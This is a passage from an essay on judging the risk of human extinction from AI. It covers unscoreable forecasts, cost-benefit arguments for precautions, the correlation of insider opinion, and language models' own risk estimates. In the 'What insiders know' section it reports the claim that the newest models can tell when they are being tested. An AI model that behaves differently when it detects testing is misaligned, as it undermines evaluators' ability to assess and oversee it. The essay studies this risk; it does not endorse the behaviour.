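That leaves personal judgement, which is reasonable to rely on when the person has a record. Weather forecasters say "30% chance of rain" on hundreds of days, and anyone can check whether it rained on about 30% of them. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way. Extinction would be decisive evidence, but no one would be left to use it, and survival would barely distinguish one low forecast from another. Someone who gives a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 gives survival a 99.62% chance, and someone who says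 3% gives it 97%. If humanity survives, the result will favour the lower forecast by only about 1.03 to 1. It would take about 112 separate worlds, all surviving, to favour it by 20 to 1.

This is a sound argument against treating the 3%, the 0.38% or Hubinger's 10% as measurements. It applies equally to low figures, including the superforecasters' one in a million for 2030 and LeCun's "effectively zero", because no one has scored those either. A critic who rejects 10% as made up but assumes that the danger is negligible is also relying on a made-up estimate.

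Even a government that declines to estimate the risk acts on an assumption about it. It acts as if the risk were small enough to accept when it puts no limits on AI, and as if it were large when it halts development for decades. Somebody therefore has to judge, at least roughly, which assumption is closer to the truth.

A rough judgement of the risk is enough to decide on cheap precautions. If a safety measure cut the chance of extinction by a tenth, it would save on average about 24 million of the eight billion people alive if the risk were 3%, and about 3 million if it were 0.38%. Either would justify a large budget. Many of the sceptics took this view, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". When FRI asked the tournament's participants how they would spend an extra $10,000 on preventing disasters, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share.

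Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody has measured the "tenth" in "cut by a tenth", and that if the stakes are high enough, even a tiny invented probability seems to justify almost anything. They would choose policies that do good across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones. Better computer security and independent testing would qualify. A treaty to stop AI research would be much harder to justify that way, because it would require large sacrifices and its value depends heavily on whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%. Their argument is therefore strongest against the most drastic proposals, though people who make such proposals can reply that better estimates may come too late.

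### What insiders know

People inside the AI companies may have better evidence than outsiders' forecasts. They use models months before the public does and see failures that the companies don't announce. Company leaders predict much faster progress than LEAP's experts do, perhaps because of what they have seen in their own laboratories, though they also have a product to sell. When insiders agreed with Coxon in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone, many people treated their agreement as inside information.

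Coxon's remark that the newest models can tell when somebody is testing them is valuable because it is an observation that outsiders with access to the models can check. Hubinger's admission that his company had no plan for aligning superintelligence is valuable for the same reason, and because it was against his employer's interest. But "above 10%" is an opinion about events that have not happened. Hubinger has better information than most people for judging steps 1 and 2, but no obvious advantage in judging whether a few thousand people on remote islands would survive a catastrophe.

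Agreement among many insiders is also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because their judgments are not independent. Many chose their jobs because they already feared AI, and they read the same essays, work on the same models and socialize with each other. If n people's errors have an average correlation of r, they count as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent people. A hundred insiders would therefore count as about two independent people if the correlation were 0.5, and about nine if it were 0.1. Nobody has measured the correlation at AI companies, but even a modest one, produced by shared culture, would remove most of the extra evidence that a large group provides.

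The same discount applies to superforecasters, who also know one another, and to academics who have spent their careers agreeing that AGI is far away. Any of them could still be right. A new observation from one insider can be stronger evidence than a hundred signatures, and the most useful thing a worried employee can publish is what they have seen the models do.

Language models' forecasts are an extreme case of opinions that are not independent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers ESPAI's general question about extinction or severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas 90% of human researchers had answered between 0% and 70%. The models were trained on much of the same text, probably including ESPAI's published results, and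 their developers trained them further on how to answer. Their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters 18% of the time. Kauk points out that a person who asks a chatbot about the risk may therefore get the impression of a consensus that does not exist among the people whose writing it was trained on.
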